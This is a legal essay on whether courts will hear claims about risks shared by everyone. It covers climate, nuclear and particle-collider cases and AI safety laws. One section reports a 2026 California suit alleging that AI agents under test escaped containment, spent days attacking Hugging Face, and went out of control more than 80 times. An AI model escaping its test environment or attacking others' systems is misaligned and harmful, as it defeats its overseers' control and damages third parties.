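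A catastrophe caused by AI could follow from a single decision to build or release one system, so a court would have less to supervise. The resident's best case would challenge an agency's failure to take one step that a statute requires, as Massachusetts did. American road transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and the Supreme Court found it enough that regulation would slow the damage from climate change without stopping it. It is less clear that restraining American AI developers would reduce the danger in proportion. Cutting a tonne of emissions helps whatever other countries do, but if a foreign company builds the fatal system a year later, the order will only have delayed the catastrophe by a year. A court might consider that delay worthwhile, particularly if people could use it to improve the safeguards, but the claimant would have to prove that they could.

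### No general duty to protect

A claimant with standing still needs a right that the government has breached. The federal Constitution offers claimants much less than the European Convention does. In the early 1980s, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received repeated reports that a man was beating his son, Joshua DeShaney. They recorded what they saw and left Joshua at home. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

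In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The Constitution forbids the state to deprive people of life or liberty without due process of law. The majority read this as a limit on what the state may do, not a duty to protect people from each other. The Osmans lost in Strasbourg because the police had too little reason to fear for their lives, but Joshua lost even though his social workers had plenty of reason to fear for him.

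The state does owe protection to people it has locked up, since they can't protect themselves. Many appeals courts also recognise a duty when officials have created the danger or made it worse. The *Juliana* plaintiffs relied on this exception, pointing to federal subsidies and drilling permits. A resident could make a similar argument if the government had funded a dangerous AI system or supplied it with computing power. Merely failing to regulate a private company would not be enough.

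Some courts require that officials put the plaintiff in special danger, as distinct from a risk to the public at large. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, is one of them. A person could therefore persuade a judge there that a universal threat injures them personally, and still lose because it threatens everyone else too.

### A right in a state constitution

State courts do not have to follow Article III, and state constitutions can contain rights that the federal one lacks. Montana's constitution guarantees a right to "a clean and healthful environment". Sixteen young people relied on it to challenge a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines and power stations. They won at trial in 2023, and Montana's supreme court upheld the ruling six to one in December 2024.

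In *Held v. Montana*, the state argued that its emissions were too small to affect the world's climate and that the plaintiffs were no worse off than anyone else. The court rejected both arguments. It held that injured people may sue even if many others share the injury, and that Montana must answer for its own contribution, whatever other places emit. Rikki Held later joined the federal suit against Trump's orders, and Montana joined on the opposing side.

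Held had two advantages in the state case that she lacked in the federal one. The state constitution stated the right she was claiming, so she did not have to derive a duty to protect her from a due process clause. The remedy was also simple, because striking down the law allowed officials to consider emissions without requiring a judge to design an energy policy. Officials in Montana may still approve a coal mine after considering its emissions, however. A state that banned its officials from considering the dangers of AI would be open to a similar challenge if its constitution protected people's safety in comparable terms, but where a state has no such ban, a court has nothing to strike down.

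## Past claims about nuclear weapons and particle colliders

Before AI, people asked courts to restrain other technologies that they feared might kill everyone. Since the 1980s, they have brought such complaints about nuclear weapons and the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energies. They lost every time a court or committee reached a final decision. Some lost for reasons specific to their case, such as suing a government that did not control the machine. Others faced objections that could apply to any danger everyone shares.

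### Radioactive waste in Port Hope

The earliest of these complaints was about a local danger. Between 1945 and 1952, the state-owned company Eldorado Nuclear dumped radioactive waste in Port Hope, a town of 10,000 people in Ontario. Residents used the material to build their houses without knowing what it was. After the pollution became known in 1975, Canada's nuclear regulator removed material from about 400 places, but some 200,000 tons of waste stayed in eight "temporary" sites, one of them about 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

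In 1980 the chair of a local environmental group complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that radioactive waste in her town threatened the right to life. She acted for herself, 129 residents who had authorised her, and the town's present and future generations. In *EHP v. Canada* (1982), reprinted in Robb's *International Environmental Law Reports*, the Committee accepted that she could complain for herself and the 129 residents, without asking whether any of them was ill or in more danger than their neighbours. It left open whether anyone can complain for future generations, and treated her reference to them as a way of stressing the matter's importance.

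She lost because the Committee's rules require complainants to try their national courts first, and she had not. She had argued that radiation injuries take so long to appear that nobody could prove one, and that the waste would stay in place during years of litigation. The Committee replied that she could have sued the owners of the dumpsites or asked a judge to rule on the regulator's duties. It added that she could now rely on the right to life in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which had come into force two years after she complained.

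### Missiles and bomb tests

In 1984 the Netherlands agreed to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles at an air base near Woensdrecht if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach an arms control agreement. Builders finished converting the base in November 1987. The next month the two countries signed a treaty that cancelled the plan before any missiles arrived. In 1990, 6,588 Dutch citizens complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the base had made them a target for nuclear attack. They also complained about other nuclear weapons still in the country.

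In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the Dutch government called the complaint an actio popularis, a claim brought on behalf of the general public. The Committee disagreed, because any number of people may complain together if each of them is a victim. But each had to show that the state had already affected their enjoyment of a right, or was about to. The Committee asked whether the weapons had created an "existing or imminent violation of their right to life, specific to each of them" and decided, with little explanation, that they had not. It added that its complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament.

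The words "specific to each of them" could mean that applicants must stand out from the public, or only that their own lives must be in danger. The second reading fits better with the Committee's view that thousands of people can be victims of the same act.

In June 1995 the French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a series of underground nuclear tests on two Pacific atolls. Residents of Tahiti complained to the UN Human Rights Committee before the first explosion. They feared that radiation would cause cancer and contaminate their food, and that further damage to the rock could lead to a catastrophic accident. They asked the Committee to request that France wait until an independent commission had found the tests safe. The Committee twice declined, and France carried out six tests before the Committee decided the case.

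In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the Committee asked whether the residents faced a "real threat", though it also used the word "imminent". France had argued that the sea would dilute any radioactive material to harmless levels, and reported that the level of caesium-137 in French Polynesia was a third of that in mainland France. The residents' lawyer replied that France was quoting only the favourable parts of its reports, but conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination and that cancers could take 10 to 30 years to develop. The Committee found that the residents had not shown they were victims. It said that scientists disagreed about the danger of a catastrophic accident and that it could not determine who was right.

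The European Commission of Human Rights, which filtered cases for the Strasbourg court, had rejected a similar request from 19 French Polynesians the previous December. It held that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough, according to European Voice (1995). It also said that judging the science was not its role.

The Committee could reasonably decline to settle a dispute about geology, since it had no means of testing the scientific claims itself. But rejecting the complaint because the dispute was unresolved puts the burden of uncertainty on the people in danger. Serious disagreement among informed scientists about whether an accident could happen is itself some evidence of a risk. The Committee could have asked whether France had investigated that risk properly, as the Strasbourg court later did in the case about waste near Naples.

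The last of these complaints, *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), concerned the Dutch Supreme Court's 2001 refusal to declare every use of nuclear weapons illegal. The complainants argued that their government's willingness to use such weapons put their lives at risk. The government replied that it had no policy of using them against its own citizens, but this did not address the risk of enemy retaliation. The Committee applied its 1993 test and again found no victims.

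The applicants had argued that "imminent" must mean something different when the danger is nuclear war. This is a good argument, because a missile can reach its target within an hour, and no committee could act in that time. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year:

- Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.
- On an average day, it is about 1 in 36,500.

War would then be a serious danger over a lifetime, but on almost any given day it would not be imminent. A strict imminence requirement therefore excludes disasters that arrive with little warning, however likely they are in the long run. The Committee's more recent general comment on the right to life refers to reasonably foreseeable threats, which gives applicants a better basis for this argument. But the Committee still looked for an imminent risk when it considered Ioane Teitiota's complaint about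 rising seas in Kiribati.

When the UN Human Rights Committee rejected the Tahitians' complaint, it repeated its view that nuclear weapons are "among the greatest threats to the right to life". It apparently saw no contradiction in holding that these weapons threaten humanity's right to life and that none of the complainants was a victim.

### Lawsuits against the collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, critics described three ways it could destroy the Earth. It might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the planet. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical form of matter that could turn everything else into more of itself. Or it might create a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which could set off a runaway reaction.

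CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, causing collisions at far higher energies without harm. Physicists also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once. If such black holes were stable and could destroy large objects, dense stars such as white dwarfs would not exist. These stars are better evidence than the Earth because astronomers could notice if they were missing, while nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

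In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that American agencies should first have assessed its environmental impact. Wagner had made similar complaints in 1999 and 2000 about a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Big Bang*. The Brookhaven collider started up in 2000 and has not produced a black hole.

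The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) relied on a law that covers only "major Federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor held that American involvement in the collider was too small to qualify. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She added that the political process was the right place to air disagreements about policy.

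The government's lawyers also argued that Sancho had no personal injury, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world, according to Tan, an editor at a University of Michigan law review. Gillmor did not rule on this argument. On appeal, a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates also argued that there was no particularized injury, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief.

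On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not adopt that argument either. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), it held that Wagner lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences". The court added that, even if that had been enough, the American government did not control the collider, so its failure to write an environmental report would not have caused the destruction of the Earth. An order against the government would not have stopped CERN, which was not a party to the case. The ruling is three pages long and does not set a precedent.

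CERN itself has immunity from the courts of its member states, and Physics World reports that a Swiss lawsuit against it failed for this reason. Similar immunity could protect an intergovernmental laboratory that developed advanced AI, but private developers don't have it.

Other critics, mainly from Germany and Austria, complained to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 August 2008 and asked it to block the collider's launch, planned for 10 September. The Court refused, but had not yet decided whether the collider violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* notes that the Court gave no reasons for the refusal. The emergency request mattered most, because a later ruling would have come too late if the applicants were right.

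### Whether an enormous harm needs less proof

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN's headquarters, sued the German government. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to seek to limit the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used. She feared that the Earth might otherwise have less than five years left. She believed Germany had to insist on the limit until somebody had disproved the warnings empirically.

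Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to take up her complaint, but its reasoning is more useful to someone who fears an AI catastrophe than that of the other rulings. The judges did not make her wait for the main proceedings in the lower courts to finish, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before then and, if she was right, she would have lost her rights for good.

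They also held that the greater the potential harm to life or health, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions, the current state of science and technology must practically rule that disaster out. If there is an intelligible way for it to happen, and scientists are discussing it or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop. But people have to accept the risk that remains beyond reasonable doubt, since nobody can exclude every conceivable disaster.

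The woman lost because she had not shown that there was any danger. She expressed a general distrust of established physics and relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. The court said that for a doubt to be reasonable, the person raising it must at least engage with the evidence against it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, quotes the judges as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

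The size of the harm did not excuse the complainant from explaining how it could happen. The judges reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster, and officials could not tell relevant warnings from unfounded predictions.

Some rough numbers show why the court needed this requirement as well as a lower threshold of probability. It gave no formula, but suppose that the state must act on a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dam will kill 1,000 people, and that the threshold falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

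- For the dam, the expected number of deaths is 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1.
- For a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, the same expected number gives a threshold of 0.1/8 billion, or 1 in 80 billion.

Nobody can say whether an invented story about the end of the world is more or less likely than 1 in 80 billion. A probability threshold that low would exclude almost nothing, so a court needs another way to reject invented stories. It could sensibly ask the claimant to explain how the disaster would happen, which a claimant can do without knowing the exact probability.

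The court contrasted the collider with nuclear power. Everyone agreed that reactors contained deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was whether engineers could control it, whereas the collider dispute was about whether a hazard existed at all.

The ruling still gives governments wide discretion. Officials must consider every defensible scientific view and gather as much information as they can, but judges only check whether they have done so. A government that assessed the risk carefully would probably win even if its conclusion was wrong. The court also left open whether Germany must protect people from dangers created by an international organisation it belongs to.

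The judges did not ask how the woman would suffer differently from other people. German law required her to claim that the state was directly and currently violating her own rights. If a threat to everyone could not meet this requirement, the court could have rejected her complaint without discussing physics.

### When the experts all work in the field

Shortly before the German decision, the American legal scholar Eric Johnson complained in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that no court had yet considered whether the collider was dangerous. He argued that the usual legal methods work badly in such a case. For example, judges usually weigh the harm to each side before granting a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity until the court has decided the case. If they treat the loss of the Earth as infinite, any probability above zero outweighs the harm from stopping the collider, but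 if they require the harm to be likely, they will ignore a 1% chance of extinction.

Expert evidence is also a problem. Judges normally rely on experts to assess scientific claims, but the people who understand a collider best are particle physicists, many of whom want to use it. Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis on such injunctions, lists the lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles.

Johnson argues that judges should examine how reliable the safety assessment is, without trying to redo the physics. They can ask how well established the underlying theory is, how carefully the scientists worked, and whether they had reasons to want a particular result. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he adds that how a risk question is framed can shield an experiment from challenge, and that courts "can and must" evaluate such risks with qualitative reasoning.

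The reliability of a risk assessment can matter more than the figure in it. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. A judge thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the real chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million (1/1,000 × 1/10,000), a hundred times the risk in the report.

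This method is weak because the judge has to guess both numbers. A conflict of interest shows that a report could be wrong, but not that there is a danger, and specialists with a stake in the outcome also assess bridges and vaccines. Doubts about the experts are therefore a better reason to order an independent review than to ban a project. These doubts also matter less when the evidence does not depend on trusting anyone's calculations. For example, CERN's critics could question its theory of black holes, but astronomers with no stake in the collider can confirm that white dwarfs exist.

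Johnson's method can also help people who warn of a danger. If physicists who had spent their careers on the collider had warned that it might destroy the Earth, a judge would have had good reason to take them seriously, because they would have been speaking against their own interests.

### Four reasons for failure

The complaints failed, or faced objections, for four reasons:

| Reason | Where it arose | Would it defeat every claim about a threat to everyone? |
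|---|---|---|
| The harm was too remote | The three nuclear weapons cases and the American collider appeal | No, but a strict test of imminence would exclude most sudden disasters |
| The claimant was not individually affected | The Dutch government and opponents of the collider suit argued this, but no decision clearly rested on it | Yes, if claimants must be in more danger than other people |
| It was the wrong defendant or court | Port Hope and the collider cases in Hawaii and Switzerland | No |
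| There was too little scientific support | The French tests and the German collider case | No |

Choosing the wrong defendant or court is the easiest problem to avoid. The Port Hope group could have gone to a Canadian judge first, and someone who sues the government that licenses an AI developer does not face CERN's immunity. Scientific support varies just as much from case to case. The German woman lost because of what she failed to explain, and a claimant with a coherent account and published evidence could pass the same test.

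Whether a danger is too remote depends partly on the facts and partly on the legal test. The cruise missiles never arrived, so the complaint about them was weak on almost any test. The complaint about the remaining nuclear weapons was stronger, because those weapons were in the country and could have drawn an attack at any time. Whether that danger was imminent depended on the meaning of "imminent". In the Istanbul case, the Strasbourg court treated the methane as having been an immediate danger almost two years before it exploded. If the Committee had taken the same approach to nuclear weapons, the applicants would still have had to show that an attack was a real possibility, but not that one was about to happen.

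Only a requirement that claimants be in more danger than other people would defeat every claim about a danger that everyone shares equally. Lawyers urged American judges to reject the collider suit for lack of a personal or particularized injury, but the judges dismissed it for other reasons. They might still have accepted the argument, since a court that has one good reason to dismiss a case rarely needs another. But these cases give little support for rejecting a claim because everyone shares the danger.

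The record of past claims cannot show how often warnings that a technology would kill everyone are correct, because no one would be alive to count a correct one. A judge might still see these claims as a series of false alarms, especially since the collider has now run for years without harming anyone, but the judge has to assess a new warning on its own evidence.

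## Claims brought by associations, officials and states

Most of the people who asked courts to restrain nuclear weapons or the particle collider said they were victims. Some legal systems also hear claimants who are not. Mayer (2026), in *Victims in Climate Litigation*, argues that judges often see only two options, hearing victims alone or letting anybody sue. Many rules fall between these two. English courts hear anyone with a "sufficient interest" in a case, and many countries let particular officials or organisations sue for the public.

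### A foundation in the Dutch courts

Dutch law normally requires a claimant to have a personal interest. But according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*, a foundation or association may also sue to protect general interests or the collective interests of other people. In 2013 Urgenda, a foundation that promotes sustainability, used this rule to demand faster cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The Dutch government had based its policy on a 30% cut from 1990 levels by 2020, but had since switched to an EU-wide target of 20%.

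In 2015, in a case brought by the Urgenda foundation, a Dutch trial court ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25%. The court relied on Dutch negligence law because it thought a foundation could not be a victim under the European Convention on Human Rights. The appeal court upheld the order in 2018 but disagreed about the Convention. It reasoned that victim status limits who can complain to the court in Strasbourg, and that Dutch judges may follow their own rules on who can sue. Since residents could rely on the Convention in a Dutch court, Urgenda could do so on their behalf if the claim fitted its mission, as InforMEA explains.

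The government then argued before the Dutch Supreme Court that the Convention guarantees individual rights and does not protect society as a whole. The court rejected this argument in December 2019. It held that when an environmental hazard endangers a whole population, the state's duty covers that population. It also held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens people, even if the harm may be far off.

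The order let the government decide how to achieve the 25% cut. The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam earlier than planned, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

Dutch associations can sue companies too. In a case against Shell, the environmental group Milieudefensie argued that it could represent a very large, loosely defined group of people. In 2021 the trial court let it act for present and future residents of the Netherlands, but not for the whole world's population, because climate change will affect people in different places differently. By that reasoning, a group claim about human extinction would be easier to bring, since extinction would affect everyone in the same way. The court also turned away more than 17,000 individual claimants because the group claim already protected their interests. It ordered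 Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, but the appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it could not determine what percentage cut a single company had to make.

### A burden postponed

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected the collider complaint, can declare a statute void but cannot award damages. The court says people may challenge a statute directly only in exceptional cases. A group of mostly young people, including the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, directly challenged a 2019 climate law that required Germany to cut emissions by 55% by 2030 but set no targets for later years.

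In March 2021 the judges held that Germany had endangered the complainants' freedom but had not breached its duty to protect their lives and health. Government advisers had estimated that from 2020 Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still do its share to limit warming. The law allowed it to use nearly all of this allowance by 2030, after which a government might have to restrict almost everything people do with fossil fuels. Because nobody could restore the allowance once it was used, the law already threatened the complainants' future freedom.

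The judges also said that people who complain about a breach of their own rights do not have to be affected differently from everyone else. Someone who challenged a German law on AI would therefore not have to explain how he would fare differently from his neighbours, as the judge in Hawaii asked Tamlyn Hunt to do. However, the court refused to hear two environmental associations. This is almost the reverse of the Strasbourg court's approach in the Swiss climate case, where the association's complaint was admissible and the individuals' complaints were not.

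The court told parliament to set targets for the years after 2030. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* lists the order as implemented. Within months, parliament moved the deadline for net zero emissions from 2050 to 2045.

The argument about freedom is harder to use against AI, because a government that lets AI companies race does not use up a measurable budget. A claimant could argue that if the state waits too long, it will have only drastic measures left, such as shutting down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. That is a reasonable objection to delay, but it does not cover extinction, because nobody would be left whose freedom the state could restrict.

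### Claims open to anyone

In 1990 the Philippine lawyer Antonio Oposa sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, on behalf of more than 40 children, including his own. They wanted the government to cancel every logging licence in the country. By their figures, the licences covered 3.9 million hectares, while only 850,000 hectares of virgin forest remained. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the children could sue for themselves, for the rest of their generation and for generations to come.

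The ruling achieved less than its reputation suggests. The Supreme Court only sent the case back for trial, and the plaintiffs never took it further. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has called the ruling a pyrrhic victory. The children could also have sued for themselves alone, so the outcome didn't depend on whether anyone can represent unborn people in court.

It mainly influenced later procedure. Since 2010, any Filipino citizen has been able to bring an environmental case on behalf of others, including people not yet born. The Philippine courts also created the writ of kalikasan ("nature"), an order against environmental damage that threatens the life, health or property of people in at least two cities or provinces. A court can use it to stop an activity or require a clean-up, but not to compensate individuals. The writ requires the harm to be widely shared, a feature that makes most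 courts suspicious.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights allows the actio popularis, which the Strasbourg court forbids. In 1996 a group from Lagos and another from New York complained to it about oil pollution in Ogoniland, in southern Nigeria. In 2001 the Commission found that Nigeria had violated the Ogoni people's rights, and thanked the two groups for bringing the case. But the Commission can only make recommendations. A UN study ten years later estimated that cleaning up Ogoniland could take 25 to 30 years.

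In the Americas, any person or group can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights on behalf of victims. States can also request advisory opinions from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights without a victim. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, requested by Chile and Colombia, the court recognised a right to a healthy climate. This right has a collective side, which protects the shared interest of present and future generations. The court added that no state may set aside the ban on conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends.

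The opinion's rule is a big step towards recognising rights against a danger to everyone, but it is about nature. An AI system could kill every human being and leave the forests intact, so a claimant would have to persuade the judges that the same reasoning covers humanity itself. The opinion also contains no order against any government, so someone has to rely on it in another case.

### One state against another

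States owe some duties to every other state, or to every party to a treaty. Lawyers call these duties erga omnes ("towards all"). In 2019 The Gambia relied on one of them when it accused Myanmar at the International Court of Justice of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, even though the alleged genocide had not affected The Gambia or its citizens.

Myanmar objected that only a specially affected state could sue. Bangladesh was the obvious candidate, since hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled there, but it had opted out of the court's jurisdiction over genocide disputes. In 2022 the judges held that all parties to the Genocide Convention have a common interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may sue any other. The court can act quickly on an emergency request, and it had already ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide and preserve evidence, but that order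 did not end the violence against the Rohingya. Hearings on whether Myanmar had committed genocide began only in January 2026, more than six years after The Gambia filed the case.

Even when a state has standing, the International Court of Justice can decide its case only if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

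A state that wanted to sue over AI would have the same trouble. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves governments to settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. States also have a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states owe this duty to all other states for the climate, and can breach it by failing to regulate companies. Any state may demand that the breach stop, but only an injured state may claim reparation for itself. A government could argue that the duty should extend to AI systems that might cause harm across borders, but the court was discussing the environment, and many governments would resist the extension.

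The UN General Assembly could avoid the need for states' consent by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did for climate change. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the court answered in 1996 that using them would generally be illegal. It could not decide about extreme cases in which a state's survival was at stake, which is when a state is most likely to use them.

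Europe has a simpler route because, as Mayer notes, the victim requirement does not apply when one state complains about another to the European Court of Human Rights. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands used the interstate procedure against Greece's military government, although the victims were Greek. Greece left the Council of Europe two years later as members prepared to suspend it. Belgium, for example, could complain that France was failing to protect people in France from AI. It probably would not, because governments seldom sue an ally and have even less reason to do so over a failure they share.

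### Guardians for future generations

A few countries have appointed an official to speak for people who are not yet born. A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and makes recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, but the commissioner cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The cost and the damage to wetlands also counted against the road, so Howe's influence is hard to judge.

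Individuals have gained little from the same law. When campaigners relied on it to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge refused to hear the argument because the law set a general, aspirational target to benefit a class of people and gave individuals no rights.

Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, who could investigate complaints from the public, intervene in court cases and tell polluters to stop. In 2012 a new constitution made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman, with weaker powers. Israel's parliament created a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. A guardian who can obstruct a government depends on later governments to keep the post, and future people cannot vote for politicians who would keep it.

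### California sues OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court. The suit followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these incidents were not 80 separate cyberattacks.

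Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety practices. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or to a considerable number of people. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way, but an attorney general doesn't have to show any injury of their own. As part of his case, Bonta has to prove that the danger is widespread, which would be a problem for a resident who sued.

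According to Mayer, New Zealand's Supreme Court has said that judges need to reconsider the rule for private claimants for harms as widespread as pollution.

Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, which is trivial for a company of that size. The court might count misleading statements separately and reach a much higher figure. Bonta is also asking for a court order, which matters more than the penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

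OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they say its chatbot has done to users.

California's case concerns catastrophic risk more directly than those do. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The judge will not have to decide whether they are right, because the agents have already broken into other people's computers, and that alone could justify an order to contain them better. This makes the suit much easier to win than one about extinction, and the same safeguards could reduce both dangers.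 For the same reason, a victory would not establish that a court can act on the risk of a catastrophe before anything has gone wrong.

### Who can enforce the new AI laws

California and New York have passed laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. California's law, SB 53, sets a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI but has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

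| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, and a new state office for companies' disclosure statements | The European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

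Neither American law lets a member of the public sue over the danger. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), only the attorney general may seek the penalties. Anyone can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a resident could not use that law to obtain them as evidence.

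The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, rules out a private right of action. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that an earlier version would give the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The final version ties the attorney general's penalties to more definite failures, such as a company not reporting an incident or not following its own plan.

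SB 53 gives one private group, employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, a claim before any catastrophe. They can sue if their company punishes them for warning the authorities about a substantial danger. They can get an emergency order, and once they show that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. This right protects their jobs but does not entitle them or residents to have the dangerous project stopped. New York's law has no equivalent because legislators dropped the whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

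The EU comes closest to allowing a private claim before harm occurs. People who think someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but they can't force it to impose a penalty. More usefully, approved consumer organisations can enforce the Act under a 2020 directive on collective claims. They can ask a court to stop a breach that "may harm" consumers' collective interests, without showing that anyone has suffered a loss.

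It is unclear how far this helps with the most dangerous systems. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and a developer would argue that consumer organisations therefore cannot enforce them. A company could also endanger people with a model it uses only internally and never offers to consumers. Even so, this is the only one of the three laws under which a private body might get an order against the danger itself before it hurts anyone.

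### Objections to letting more people sue

If anybody could sue over a danger to everyone, courts might face far more claims than they could handle. Until 2004, for example, California let anyone sue under its unfair competition law on behalf of the general public, even if the business had done nothing to them. One law firm sued thousands of car repair shops, restaurants and other small businesses, often over minor breaches of regulations, and offered to drop the cases for money. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. That restriction is one reason Bonta can use the law against OpenAI and the resident can't.

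Other places have had less trouble with broad rights to sue. Bavaria has let anyone challenge a Bavarian law before its constitutional court since the 1940s. Indian judges have let people bring public interest cases since around 1980, sometimes by letter, but the economist Varun Gauri found in 2009 that such cases made up only a small part of the Supreme Court's work. The law firm in California could make money because each small business was willing to pay to avoid a trial. A claim asking only that a government regulate AI offers no such profit. Courts can also deal with many similar claims at once, as the Strasbourg court did in its pilot judgment on the waste near Naples. Dutch judges can choose one organisation to lead when several bring the same claim.

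A more serious worry is that judges will end up making policy, which was central to Scalia's defence of strict standing rules. In 1998, after a lawyer sued in the public interest, India's Supreme Court ordered all of Delhi's buses to switch to natural gas by a deadline it set. The air improved for a while, but it is not obvious that a court should choose the fuel for buses.

Claimants who fear a new technology can also persuade a court to block something that would save lives. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court used the writ of kalikasan to stop farmers from growing golden rice commercially until the government proved it safe. Scientists had engineered the rice to contain a source of vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Regulators in several countries had found it safe to eat. Courts could block beneficial AI in the same way, and the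 patients who might have benefited would not necessarily be in court.

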